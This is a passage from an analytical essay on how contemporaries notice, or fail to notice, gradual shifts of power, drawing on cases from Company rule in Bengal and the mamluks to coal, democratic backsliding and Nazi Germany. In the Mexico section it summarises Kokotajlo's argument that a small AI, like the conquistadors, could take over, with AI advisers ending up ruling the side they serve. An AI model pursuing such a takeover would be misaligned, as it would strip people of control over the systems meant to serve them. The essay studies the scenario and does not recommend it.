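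Parliament also took notice before long, and in 1772 the House of Commons set up an inquiry into the Company. The topics of inquiry in the *Report from the select committee* include how the Company had acquired its "present possessions", divided into periods at the revolution of 1757 and the diwani of 1765, which historians still use as turning points.

Parliament was also the Company's principal, since the Company traded and governed under British law, and Parliament never permanently lost control of it. Parliament imposed a governor-general and council in 1773 and a supervising board in 1784, then ended Company rule after most of the Company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857. The Company had gone from being the nawab's delegate to being his master within eight years of Plassey, but it could not do the same to Parliament because it needed Parliament to renew its charter and, in 1773, needed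 a government loan to stay solvent. Parliament also had its own revenue, army and navy, and could find other people to govern India. Distance does not explain why Parliament kept control and the nawab lost it, since the nawab lived much nearer to the Company's officials in India.

### Slave soldiers in Egypt

In Egypt, slave soldiers took power in a single day. Al-Salih Ayyub, a member of Saladin's dynasty, became sultan in Cairo in 1240. Other troops had deserted him, so he bought boys from the steppe, mostly Kipchak Turks, and had them trained as soldiers. Such men were called mamluks, meaning "owned". They had no relatives or land in Egypt and depended on him for everything, so they seemed the safest people to entrust with power.

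Al-Salih's mamluks depended on him and not on his family. He died in November 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt, and his mamluks did much to defeat the crusaders the following February. His son Turanshah then arrived and began giving the best posts to his own followers. Chroniclers report that he got drunk and slashed the tops off candles, saying he would do the same to the mamluks. On 2 May 1250 they killed him. They made his father's widow sultan, and then one of their own commanders. Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

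Nobody could miss this, and the danger was old. Turkish slave soldiers had murdered a caliph in Iraq in 861, then installed and removed his successors for most of the next decade. Turanshah clearly knew how strong the mamluks were, since he tried to replace them. But he made his intentions plain before he had anyone who could protect him from the mamluks.

### The Spaniards in Mexico

The conquest of Mexico was just as visible. It features in the debate about AI because of an essay for the research group AI Impacts, in which Kokotajlo (2020) argued that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. He inferred that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think.

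Kokotajlo's examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. When he attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Kokotajlo therefore suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, and the advisers somehow end up ruling it.

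He wrote that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail, and that they prove nothing about AI. When readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success, he limited the claim to times of "chaos & disruption". He dropped this limit after reading three long histories, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, said that his overall opinion had not changed. Albuquerque is his best answer to the objection about disease, since plague played no part in the Portuguese victories.

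Historians would correct several points in Kokotajlo's account. He writes that the conquistadors did not have many failures, but Matthew Restall, a leading historian of the conquest, stresses that most such expeditions failed. Only four of the roughly 300 men who marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528 survived. Albuquerque never completed his plan to control the ocean's trade, because he could not take Aden. Restall also doubts that Cortés ruled Tenochtitlan through a captive emperor, a story that rests largely on Cortés's own word. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that Spanish accounts present the conquest as a just war.

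The city-state of Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for generations, and its leaders used the Spaniards against them. In July 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses, and the survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, where their hosts could have killed them. According to Spanish accounts, Aztec envoys offered Tlaxcala an alliance, and a Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, urged his city to accept and turn on the Spaniards. The other leaders overruled him, and Cortés had him hanged the next year.

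The fall of Tenochtitlan was a victory for the Tlaxcalans. They kept their own city government under the Spanish crown, and in the 1550s they commissioned a large painted cloth that shows them as partners in the conquest. Kokotajlo says the Spaniards betrayed their allies. In Tlaxcala's case this took decades, as royal officials gradually reduced its privileges, more settlers arrived, and epidemics killed most of the native population of central Mexico. In 1521 a coalition of Mexican cities could probably still have expelled the Spaniards. By the end of the century it could not, and the change can't be dated to any single year.

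### The stage that people missed

Contemporaries in these cases recognised the strength of their helpers, and some also saw that they were losing the ability to dismiss them. The plotters at Plassey and the leaders of Tlaxcala wanted their foreign soldiers because those soldiers were strong. Mir Qasim, Turanshah and Xicotencatl the Younger realised that the helpers were becoming masters, and all three tried to stop it.

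Power shows only when somebody resists, so rulers often can't know whether they can still dismiss those who serve them without trying. Mir Qasim's attempt might have worked, and it would be unfair to call him blind to the shift in power before the battle of Buxar. Once he and his allies had lost, Clive's committee recognised almost at once that no nawab could undo the result. No such test took place in Awadh or Tlaxcala, so it is much harder to date when dismissal stopped being possible there, and people had less chance of noticing.

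They seem to have overlooked the decline of their own alternatives more often. Mir Qasim gave up three districts to settle a debt, and Shuja-ud-Daula agreed to pay for borrowed troops. Each concession helped the Company keep an army that the ruler could not later dismiss, though neither looked like a transfer of power. The villagers could likewise watch their captain closely for ten years and find him no stronger than when they hired him, even if they had lost the ability to guard the village themselves. They would be more likely to notice that loss if they tried to guard it without him for a week.

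## Small differences in growth that add up

The Harts could also come to dominate the village without managing its grain or guarding it. If their wealth grew slightly faster than everyone else's for long enough, they would eventually own nearly everything. Nobody would have given them a job to do, and the whole village might be getting richer in most years.

### The arithmetic of overtaking

Suppose the Harts' wealth grows at a rate *g*₁ and everyone else's combined wealth grows at *g*₂. If the ratio between the two starts at *R*₀, then after *t* years it is

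*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ × e^((*g*₁ − *g*₂)*t*)

Only the difference between the rates matters. The Harts gain just as quickly if they grow at 3% in a village growing at 1% as they do if they stand still while everyone else shrinks by 2%.

The Harts' share of all the wealth is *R*/(1 + *R*). On a graph this makes an S-curve, which is almost flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. At a share of 10% the ratio is 1 to 9, and at 90% it is 9 to 1, so to get from one to the other the ratio must grow 81-fold. That takes

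ln(81)/(*g*₁ − *g*₂) ≈ 4.39/(*g*₁ − *g*₂) years,

where a difference of 2 percentage points counts as 0.02.

| Difference in growth | From 1% to 10% | From 10% to 50% | From 10% to 90% | Fastest rise in the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 120 years | 110 years | 220 years | 0.5 points a year |
| 5 points a year | 48 years | 44 years | 88 years | 1.25 points a year |
| 30 points a year | 8 years | 7 years | 15 years | 7.5 points a year |

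The shift is hard to notice in the early years. If the Harts start with 1% of the village's wealth and their wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they own only 3.2% after sixty years. But the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's has more than tripled. Someone who plotted that ratio on a logarithmic scale would see a straight line from the first decade and could estimate when the Harts would own half.

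It is also easy to miss the year when the Harts' share passes 50%. Their share rises fastest then, but by only half a point a year. The neighbour who compares the present with the average of the last five years would feel a gain of 1.5 points. Nothing else need happen that year, since both sides grow at the same rates as the year before. If their growth rates differed by 30 points, she would feel a gain of about 20 points, which is hard to overlook.

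Even a careful count may give the wrong date. If she underestimates the Harts' wealth by 10% and overestimates everyone else's by 10%, she will date the crossover ten years late when the growth rates differ by 2 percentage points, and twenty years late when they differ by 1.

Growth rates seldom stay constant for two centuries, and owning half the wealth does not make a family dominant if the council can still tax it.

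### Coal in England

But real data can follow the curve closely. On the economics website VoxEU, the historian E. A. Wrigley published estimates of all the energy people used in England and Wales from the 1560s to the 1850s, including food and fodder for human and animal muscle, firewood, wind, water and coal. Over that period, coal use grew by about 1.9% a year and the use of everything else by about 0.3%. The last column below shows what the formula gives for a constant difference of 1.6 percentage points.

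| Decade | Coal's share of energy | Share according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 11% | 11% |
| 1600–09 | 19% | 18% |
| 1650–59 | 33% | 33% |
| 1700–09 | 50% | 52% |
| 1750–59 | 61% | 70% |
| 1800–09 | 79% | 84% |
| 1850–59 | 92% | 92% |

The first and last rows match by construction, but the others did not have to. Coal became the country's main source of energy in about 1700, but nobody at the time could have known it because, like Darwin in his Welsh valley, they lacked the concept they needed. Londoners knew that they burned a lot of coal, but to compare it with oats for horses and bread for labourers they would have needed a common unit, and physicists developed the modern concept of energy only in the mid-nineteenth century.

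Coal removed a limit on growth that leading economists of the next century still believed in. Because coal has no interests of its own, this was not a shift of dominance.

### Who noticed the industrial revolution

Average incomes in Britain rose slowly during the industrial revolution. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts the growth of output per head at 0.19% a year from 1700 to the 1750s, 0.44% from then to the 1800s, and 0.74% from the 1800s to the 1850s. At 0.44%, someone who was twenty in 1770 and fifty in 1800 would have seen output per head rise by about 14%, which wars and bad harvests could easily hide.

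The pace was not new either, since output per head had grown at 0.76% a year in the half-century after the Black Death and at 0.82% in the late seventeenth century. But the population was falling in those periods, which left more land and equipment for each survivor. After 1800 output per head rose while the population grew by 1.34% a year. Even a statistician with all of Broadberry's figures would have had to look at output per head and population together to see anything unusual.

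Economists still disagree about when growth began. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) find no trend growth per person before the 1660s, followed by two accelerations, one before the industrial revolution and one after it. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) date the start of productivity growth to 1600. They estimate that productivity rose by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. They also explain that many workers saw little benefit because the population grew so fast that it held real wages down.

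Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), calls the transformation "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". A man in the street in the 1790s knew that France was having a revolution, he writes, but would have been astonished to hear that he was living through a more important one himself. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the period, did not expect it either, and they had a good argument for ruling it out:

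1. All production needs labour, capital and land. Labour and capital can increase, but the supply of land is fixed.
2. Land supplies nearly all raw materials as well as food. More cloth requires more sheep pasture, and more iron requires more woodland, because smelters burn charcoal.
3. A growing economy must therefore farm worse land, or work the existing land harder, and each extra worker or pound of capital then produces less.
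4. Profits and wages fall until growth stops. Better techniques can only delay this.

Their reasoning fitted every economy that had existed before. It failed because coal provided heat, and later steam power, without taking up farmland or forest. The three economists may also have been less gloomy than Wrigley suggests. Some historians of economics think they regarded growth as normal and its end as distant, perhaps only theoretical. Either way, they had no reason to predict two centuries of continuous growth.

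Others saw the change sooner because they looked at the part of the economy that was growing fastest. Between 1801 and 1851 industrial output grew by 3% a year and farm output by 0.74%. In 1814 Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate who had tried to add up the wealth of the British Empire, wrote that the progress of manufactures over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility", and singled out steam engines and textile machinery.

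A year later the cotton manufacturer Robert Owen went further, writing that people in trade and manufacturing had been an insignificant part of the country's wealth, influence and population thirty or forty years earlier but now outnumbered those in farming. He took the numbers from the 1811 census, which counted about 896,000 families in agriculture and 1,129,000 in trade and manufactures. Owen exaggerated how suddenly this had happened, since by Broadberry's figures a third of the workforce was already in industry in 1759. But he recognised the trend and part of how it affected who had influence, two years before Ricardo published his main work.

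Owen could do this because somebody had begun to count. Broadberry's figures show fewer people working in industry than in farming in 1759, and more in 1801. If both grew steadily in between, industry overtook farming in about 1775, a quarter of a century before the first British census. Measured by the value of output, industry was already ahead in 1700, but by 1801 the two were almost level again because machines had made manufactured goods cheaper. A landowner who looked only at value could have concluded that farming was gaining.

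The name "industrial revolution" came later. The French diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto wrote in 1799 that an industrial revolution had begun in France. In 1837 the French economist Adolphe Blanqui used the phrase for what James Watt's steam engine and Richard Arkwright's spinning machines had done to England. Friedrich Engels, who had worked at his family's cotton firm in Manchester, wrote in 1845 that people were "only now beginning" to recognise the revolution's historical importance. The phrase became common in English after 1884, when the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures appeared in print.

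"Imperceptible" is too strong, because manufacturers and skilled workers, including the Luddites who smashed machines from 1811, knew that their own trades were changing. It was much harder to see that the growth would not stop. Wrigley thinks people did not fully appreciate this until Karl Marx's generation, that is, until about the middle of the nineteenth century.

### How long the landowners held on

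The British landed class, which some writers on AI use as an analogy, kept its dominance for most of the nineteenth century, though it would have lost it by about 1800 if power had followed employment. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of the historian David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), about 80% of all land in Britain and Ireland belonged to roughly 7,500 families in the 1870s, and the nobility and gentry supplied 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons in 1880. They also filled almost the whole House of Lords.

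According to *Aristocrats at Bay* in First Things, Cannadine argues that the landed class had as much power in the 1870s as it had ever had. The historian Jonathan Parry disagrees about how secure it had been. Reviewing another of Cannadine's books in the London Review of Books, he describes a class that was "beleaguered as never before" by the 1820s and survived by adapting. Aristocrats widened the vote in 1832 and organised and led political parties. If Parry is right, the landowners noticed the threat half a century before their decline and managed it well.

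Landowners also shared in the growth that was supposed to displace them. Many had coal under their fields or owned the land that towns were spreading over. A landowner who collected royalties from a mine belonged to both of the groups that the formula treats as separate.

Landowners lost a major conflict in 1846, when Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that protected the price of British grain. The repeal did them surprisingly little harm for thirty years. Then, in the late 1870s, railways reached the North American prairies and Britain began importing large amounts of cheap wheat, just as its farmers were suffering repeated disastrous harvests, and land values collapsed. By this time landowners could not get the tariffs back, even with most of the seats in the Commons.

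Their hold on office then weakened gradually. Elected county councils took over from the local gentry. Middle-class officials replaced well-connected men in the Colonial Office after 1900, the Home Office in 1908 and the Treasury in 1911. The House of Lords rejected the budget of 1909, which taxed land, and in 1911 the Commons ended its permanent veto over laws. Between the world wars, barely a tenth of MPs came from landed families.

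By the 1880s people in or near the landed class were openly discussing its decline. Lawrence Stone, reviewing Cannadine in the London Review of Books, reports that Gladstone worried in 1884 about an influx of vulgar new money, and that the courtier Lord Esher wrote in 1910, "Here we are, overwhelmed by the middle classes." In 1895 Oscar Wilde had Lady Bracknell complain in *The Importance of Being Earnest* that land "gives one position, and prevents one from keeping it up". The joke depended on a London audience already knowing about falling rents.

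Some peers understood their loss of income better than their loss of power. After the Liberals won a huge majority in 1906, the Conservative leader Arthur Balfour boasted that the result would change nothing, because the Lords would stop any bill they disliked. The peers did stop several, and seem to have taken this as proof that their veto was safe, but each use gave the Commons another reason to abolish it.

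The British aristocracy's wealth declined later than its political power. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, collected the official valuations of the estates of 3,074 hereditary peers. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value between the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but the peers' average wealth rose in real terms over that period. It began to fall only after the First World War, when the top rate of inheritance tax doubled. An article on the same research in The Conversation reports that average wealth fell from more than £20 million in today's money to about £5 million, though the typical peer was still a millionaire.

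These valuations leave out land tied up in family settlements, and most of the great estates were settled this way. The researchers reasonably argue that the income from settled land ended up in the owner's personal wealth anyway, but the data could still miss much of a fall in the value of the estates themselves.

Governments also gave titles to brewers, bankers and manufacturers who were far richer than the old landed families. According to *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, these newcomers kept peers' average wealth up between the wars and hid the decline, which became serious only from the Second World War. Anyone who judged the old families by the average wealth of the House of Lords would have thought they were doing well, because that average included the newcomers who were overtaking them.

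### The United States overtakes Britain

Britain had far better statistics in 1900 than in 1800, but its officials still struggled to tell how it compared with other powers. In *The Weary Titan*, Friedberg studies how they judged Britain's industrial, financial, naval and military power between 1895 and 1905. He argues that they were slow to understand the early signs of decline, partly because they relied on simple indicators that were often misleading.

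In 1903, for example, Joseph Chamberlain, who had just resigned as colonial secretary, began a campaign for tariffs and pointed to Britain's sluggish exports as a sign of ruin. His opponents took the trade figures as a sign of prosperity. Ten years later a tract by the Cobden Club, a free-trade society, was still contrasting "wonderfully progressive trade" with his "dismal prophecies". Britain was getting richer while falling behind its rivals, so each side could find figures to support its case.

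From 1889 the official standard for Britain's navy was a fleet equal to the next two largest combined, which for most of the 1890s meant those of France and Russia. Counting battleships this way did not show which countries had the steel and money for a great fleet but had not yet built one. But Lord Selborne, who headed the Admiralty, wrote privately in 1901 that the Americans could build a larger navy than Britain's whenever they chose to pay for it, and that his countrymen had not yet realized this.

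Quite a few people living through the shift noticed it. Gladstone wrote in 1878 that the United States would before long be stronger than Britain. The journalist W. T. Stead published *The Americanization of the World* in 1902, subtitled "The Trend of the Twentieth Century". The Oxford University Department for Continuing Education describes a public debate about "National Efficiency" in these years, driven partly by growing awareness of industrial rivals.

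Historians also disagree about how much Britain declined. According to a review on E-International Relations, Keith Neilson argued in 1991 that accounts of Britain's decline before 1914 were greatly exaggerated. He accepted that other economies were catching up, but thought Britain's other strengths could make up for it. If he is right, officials who felt secure in 1900 missed less than Friedberg suggests.

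The date of the crossover depends on the measure. Broadberry compares output per worker and finds that Americans were already 54% ahead in industry in about 1870. They drew level in farming by about 1890 and in services by about 1910. British workers were still ahead across the whole economy in 1890 because a larger share of Americans worked on farms, where output per worker was low. In 1870, farms had employed half of American workers and 22% of British workers.

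Frankema, Woltjer and Smits (2013), in *Changing Economic Leadership*, review a long argument about when American income per head overtook Britain's. The standard figures, by the economist Angus Maddison, put this after 1900. Marianne Ward and John Devereux put it around the middle of the nineteenth century. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson think that Americans were already richer before their war of independence began in 1775, and then fell back. From their own estimates, Frankema and colleagues favour an earlier date than Maddison's, but they add that incomes in the two countries were so close in the 1880s and 1890s that no single date makes much sense.

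| Measure | When the United States passed Britain |
|---|---|
| Income per head (Lindert and Williamson) | Before 1775, then fell back |
| Income per head (Ward and Devereux) | About 1850 |
| Population | 1850s |
| Output per worker in industry | Before 1870 |
| Total output | 1870s |
| Steel production | Late 1880s |
| Output per worker, whole economy (Broadberry) | Between 1890 and 1910 |
| Income per head (Maddison) | After 1900 |
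| Battleships | Equal by treaty in 1922 |
| Main international currency | Between the 1920s and the 1950s |

The formula explains why experts with the same archives can disagree by decades about when a crossover happened. Between 1870 and 1910, American output per worker grew only about 0.7 points a year faster than British. At that rate, an error of 10% in comparing the two levels moves the estimated crossover date by fourteen years. That is not a large error when economists have to compare the prices of bread, coal and haircuts in two countries.

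### What statistics can and cannot reveal

Nobody added up Britain's energy in 1700 or counted its workers in 1775, so those crossovers went unnoticed. Counting made such shifts visible, as Owen found when he opened the census. But by 1900 the British had so many statistics that anyone who wanted to believe the country was still ahead could find one to support that belief. Officials might have done better to decide in advance which measures mattered and what result would change their minds.

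All of these are measures of resources. A record of who got their way in Anglo-American disputes, like the one the Harts' neighbour needed, would have been short and easier to read. It would have shown Britain giving way in the western hemisphere while its politicians were still arguing about exports. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain accept arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. The British government refused, then agreed the next year, though the tribunal eventually awarded it most of the land. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal say over a canal across Central America. In 1903 the British judge on a tribunal about the Alaskan border sided with the Americans against Canada.

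Elsewhere Britain could act without American consent for much longer. The clearest test came in 1956, when British troops landed at Suez and the United States refused to support the pound until they left, which they did within weeks. By then the American economy had been larger than Britain's for about eighty years.

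## Takeovers in small steps, and people who notice but stay silent

A record of disputes between the council and the Harts would show when the council stopped challenging the family, but not why. The councillors may not have realised how strong the Harts had become, in which case the shift went unnoticed. Or they may have noticed and kept quiet, because a challenge looked hopeless or because each was waiting for somebody else to go first.

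### Steps too small to fight over

Someone who wants to take a lot from people who would resist can take it a little at a time, a method called salami tactics. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the term goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, like slices of salami. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on threats between states, the economist Thomas Schelling thought a child must have invented the method. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

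The tactic works because most rules are vague at the edges and enforcing them takes money or effort. Suppose the Harts plan to move their fence onto a neighbour's land twenty times, taking a strip worth 3 coins each time. Suing them would cost her 10 coins and stop them for good. No single strip is worth a lawsuit, but all twenty are worth 60 coins. If she knew the plan, she would sue over the first strip. If she were unsure and had to decide at once, suing would be worthwhile when she put the chance of losing the other nineteen strips above about 12%, because her expected loss would then exceed the 10 coins she would spend on the lawsuit (3 + 0.12 × 57 ≈ 10).

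But she doesn't have to decide at once. She can let the first strip go and see whether the Harts take a second. She loses little this way and learns a lot. Waiting is sensible as long as the court will still hear her on the same terms, but disastrous if one of the early steps gives the Harts a say in who sits as judge. Although she sees the fence move every time, she doesn't know what the Harts intend.

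Schelling warned that the tactic can fail. The Soviet Union expanded its military presence in Cuba bit by bit, until in 1962 the United States would no longer tolerate it. As a defence, he suggested getting a reputation for occasionally overreacting. If the neighbour sometimes sues over a trifle, the Harts can't be sure that any strip is small enough to take without a lawsuit.

### Elected leaders who enlarge their own powers

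The political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls gradual takeovers by elected leaders "executive aggrandizement" in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). The leader weakens the checks on his power one by one through votes, referendums and laws, so he can present each change as the will of the people. Since the Cold War, coups against democracies have become rarer and this slower method more common.

Bermeo gives several reasons why resistance to this kind of takeover tends to be fragmented. New rules for electoral commissions or district boundaries are too arcane to draw street protests. Judges and journalists who object look like special interests defending themselves. There is seldom a "bright spark" to set off a protest, and the leader usually has majority support. In Ecuador, 82% of voters backed President Rafael Correa's plan for an assembly to write a new constitution, and the assembly then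 sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess. Correa had said that his side "had won the elections, but not power". All of this happened in public, and many people who noticed it approved.

People's actions can reveal little about whether they see a danger. In Turkey's 2010 referendum, some people who saw a threat to democracy voted the same way as people who saw none. The government put twenty-six constitutional amendments to the vote as one package. Most were popular reforms, but a few made it easier to fill the courts with loyalists. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) describes how opponents of authoritarian rule split. Some judged each amendment separately and voted yes, under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Others saw an imminent threat to democracy and opposed the package. A third group saw the same threat but voted yes because they thought a defeat would make the government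 more authoritarian.

Somer and McCoy also report that Turkish opposition politicians admit in private how unfair elections have become but avoid complaining about it in public. They have a good reason, since supporters who think an election is unwinnable may not vote.

Bermeo thought that gradual declines in democracy were easier to reverse than coups, because some electoral competition survives. One of her examples was the Venezuelan opposition's victory in the 2015 legislative elections, but the government then stripped the new legislature of its powers. Hungary is better evidence for her view. After taking office in 2010, Viktor Orbán rewrote the constitution and the electoral law, while his allies acquired much of the press. On 8 April 2026, Somer and McCoy still counted Hungary among nine countries where democracy was eroding. Four days later, the opposition party Tisza won 55.3% of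 the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, on a turnout of 79%, according to D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026).

Hungarian voters could still remove Orbán after sixteen years, so by the definition used here he had not become dominant over them. They could not have been sure of that without trying. Removing him did not restore what he had changed, and Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, considers that restoration the harder task.

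### Whether citizens detect the steps

In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) directly tested how people respond to small steps, using a more reliable study than Gino and Bazerman's discredited ones on cheating. In January 2024, 4,234 American adults read about an imaginary governor of their own state. The governor shared their policy views and, unless they were independents, their party. He took six actions, three months apart in the story, and after each one participants said whether they would vote to remove him.

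Three of the four groups read about actions that damaged democracy. The mildest was barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities, and the worst was a proposal to abolish the state's bipartisan election commission. One group read about the actions in order from mildest to worst, another from worst to mildest, and the third in a mixed order. The fourth group read about six controversial but democratic actions, such as vetoing a bill.

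Among people who saw the mildest action first, 30% wanted to remove the governor after one action and 46% after two. Among those who saw the worst first, the figures were 52% and about 68%. By the sixth action the difference had disappeared, and only 18% or 19% of each group had never voted to remove him. Starting small delayed opposition to the governor, but it did not hide what he was doing from most people.

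Such a leader may need only time, if he uses it to change how elections work. In the experiment, the rules for removing him stayed the same. Participants also received a short, neutral description of every action, nobody defended the actions, and participants faced no consequences for voting against him. Even the mildest action was fairly conspicuous, since people in an earlier survey had rated its harm to democracy at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 68 for the worst. 60% of the fourth group eventually voted to remove a governor who had done nothing undemocratic, so part of the result has little to do with democracy. The experiment suggests that most people can recognise a trend when somebody lays out the steps in order.

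Real leaders explain themselves, and their supporters tend to believe them. In a Polish experiment, *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, people were fairly alert to changes in checks and balances. But whichever party was responsible, its supporters judged the reformers' intentions benign and other people judged them malicious. In very preliminary results from five countries, reported in *How Ordinary Citizens Detect and Evaluate Democratic Regression*, people noticed threats to elections more readily than threats to courts or civil liberties. They also noticed less when a leader's justification matched their own politics.

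Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025) use a formal model to show that voters who firmly oppose authoritarian rule may still keep supporting a government that is dismantling the rule of law, if they can't tell whether a reform is what it appears to be or preparation for something worse. This can happen even when voters are neither partisan nor careless. Like the neighbour watching her fence, they have noticed the event but disagree or are unsure about what it means for who rules.

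### Germany after 1933

The best-known account of a takeover in small steps is *They Thought They Were Free* (1955) by Milton Mayer, an American journalist who lived in a small town in Hesse after the war and interviewed ten men who had been Nazis. Its famous passage comes from a colleague of Mayer's, a philologist who had privately disliked the Nazis. He told Mayer that each step was so small, or so well explained, that people could not see the whole developing, just as a farmer does not see his corn growing until one day it is over his head.

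The main political steps were large. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Within a month an emergency decree had suspended civil liberties. In March, with its Communist members in prison or in hiding, parliament gave his government the power to make laws on its own. Only the Social Democrats voted against it. By mid-July the Nazi Party was the only legal party. A university teacher who read a newspaper knew all this. The philologist's image of the corn better fits the following ten years, between his own examples of the "German Firm" stickers on shop windows in 1933 and the gas chambers.

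He also contradicts himself. He says that people living through the process could not notice it, but he adds that men like him "sensed better", that he shared his worries with colleagues who called him an alarmist, and that he kept waiting for one great shock that would bring others to his side. So he had noticed something he wanted to resist, but he wasn't certain where it would lead and had no one to resist it with.

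The philologist had an obvious motive for stressing how hard it was to see what was happening. He was talking to an American after a war that Germany had started and lost, and "I could not see it" is easier to live with than "I saw it and did nothing". His claims of blindness therefore deserve less trust than his admissions against himself. He calls men like himself greater offenders than the convinced Nazis, and he remembers department meetings about hiring at which "no one stood". Mayer headed another chapter "Everybody Knew" "Nobody Knew", so he evidently knew how much such claims conflict.

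Hindsight would have distorted even an honest memory. A sticker in a shop window could be called "the first step" only once the later steps had happened, so that description is what Danto called a narrative sentence.

A story the philologist knew only by word of mouth suggests, if true, that at least one insider understood how little his verdict decided. In 1942 or 1943, a judge in Leipzig tried a Jewish man for an offence the man had not committed. The judge acquitted him, and the Party seized him as he left the courtroom. The judge could not forgive himself, because a long prison sentence would probably have saved the man's life.

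Victor Klemperer, who taught French literature in Dresden, kept a diary throughout Nazi rule, recording events without hindsight. It was published in German in 1995. The Nazis classed him as a Jew although he had become a Protestant. On 10 March 1933, less than six weeks after Hitler took office, he wrote that this was a complete revolution and a party dictatorship, and marvelled that all the forces opposed to it seemed to have vanished. He then recorded each step as it came. He lost his professorship in 1935, then the use of libraries, his car and his house, and in 1942 his cat, because Jews could no longer keep pets. In 1944 he compared such measures to mosquito bites, a thousand of which are worse than a blow on the head, and said he was noting them down.

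Klemperer almost immediately recognised the events, the trend and what they meant for who held power. He was worse at judging whether Germans could still undo the change. He repeatedly expected the regime to collapse soon, and in 1934 he and his wife built a house outside Dresden.

Klemperer was one man, with more reason than most to pay attention. The April 1933 law that purged Jews from the civil service threatened his livelihood, while it might create a vacancy for a non-Jewish colleague. Many Germans also liked what they saw. Even so, his diary refutes the philologist's strongest claim, because he noticed the process while living through it. He found it much harder to learn what other Germans thought. He collected remarks by shopkeepers, workers and strangers under the heading *vox populi*, the voice of the people, and they contradicted one another.

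### Why people who notice stay silent

Klemperer's task was so hard because of what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which means saying in public something other than what one thinks in private, under social pressure or in the face of danger. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran reasons that a single voice rarely changes the outcome, so people mostly weigh the risk of speaking against the discomfort of lying. Everyone who keeps quiet makes dissent look rarer, which makes speaking riskier for everyone else.

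A whole population can misjudge how many of its members dislike the regime. After the East German regime fell in 1989, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Kuran reports that only 5% said yes and about three-quarters said they had been completely surprised. Many had disliked the regime for years without knowing how many of their neighbours did too.

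Surveys from authoritarian countries are therefore hard to interpret. The German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung compared citizens' ratings of democracy in their own countries with experts' scores and found that people in established autocracies often rate their country as a genuine democracy. The foundation attributes this to propaganda, but some of those people may have given a stranger the safe answer. Fear is a less likely explanation in newer European Union member states. *Democracy in the Eye of the Beholder* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2023) reports that satisfaction with democracy rose there, even in places where experts saw decline.

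In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) shows how much can depend on who would act first. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before he will. Granovetter imagines a hundred people in a square who might riot, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins him. The two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all hundred are rioting.

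If one person's threshold is changed from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) is the share acting at time *t*, then

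*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first crowd this happens at 100% and in the second at 1%.

If the hundred people are villagers who all think the Harts have too much power, one small difference decides whether a visitor finds an uprising or a village that seems content. Mayer's philologist similarly said that if one person had stood up in his department meetings, others might have followed.

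The example exaggerates how fragile protest is. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the result less sensitive to such gaps. In the second crowd, if one of the two people with threshold 2 acts on a whim, the other joins and the riot spreads. So one missing person probably isn't enough to explain a silence that lasts for decades. Punishment, for instance, could help explain it, because it raises everybody's threshold at once.

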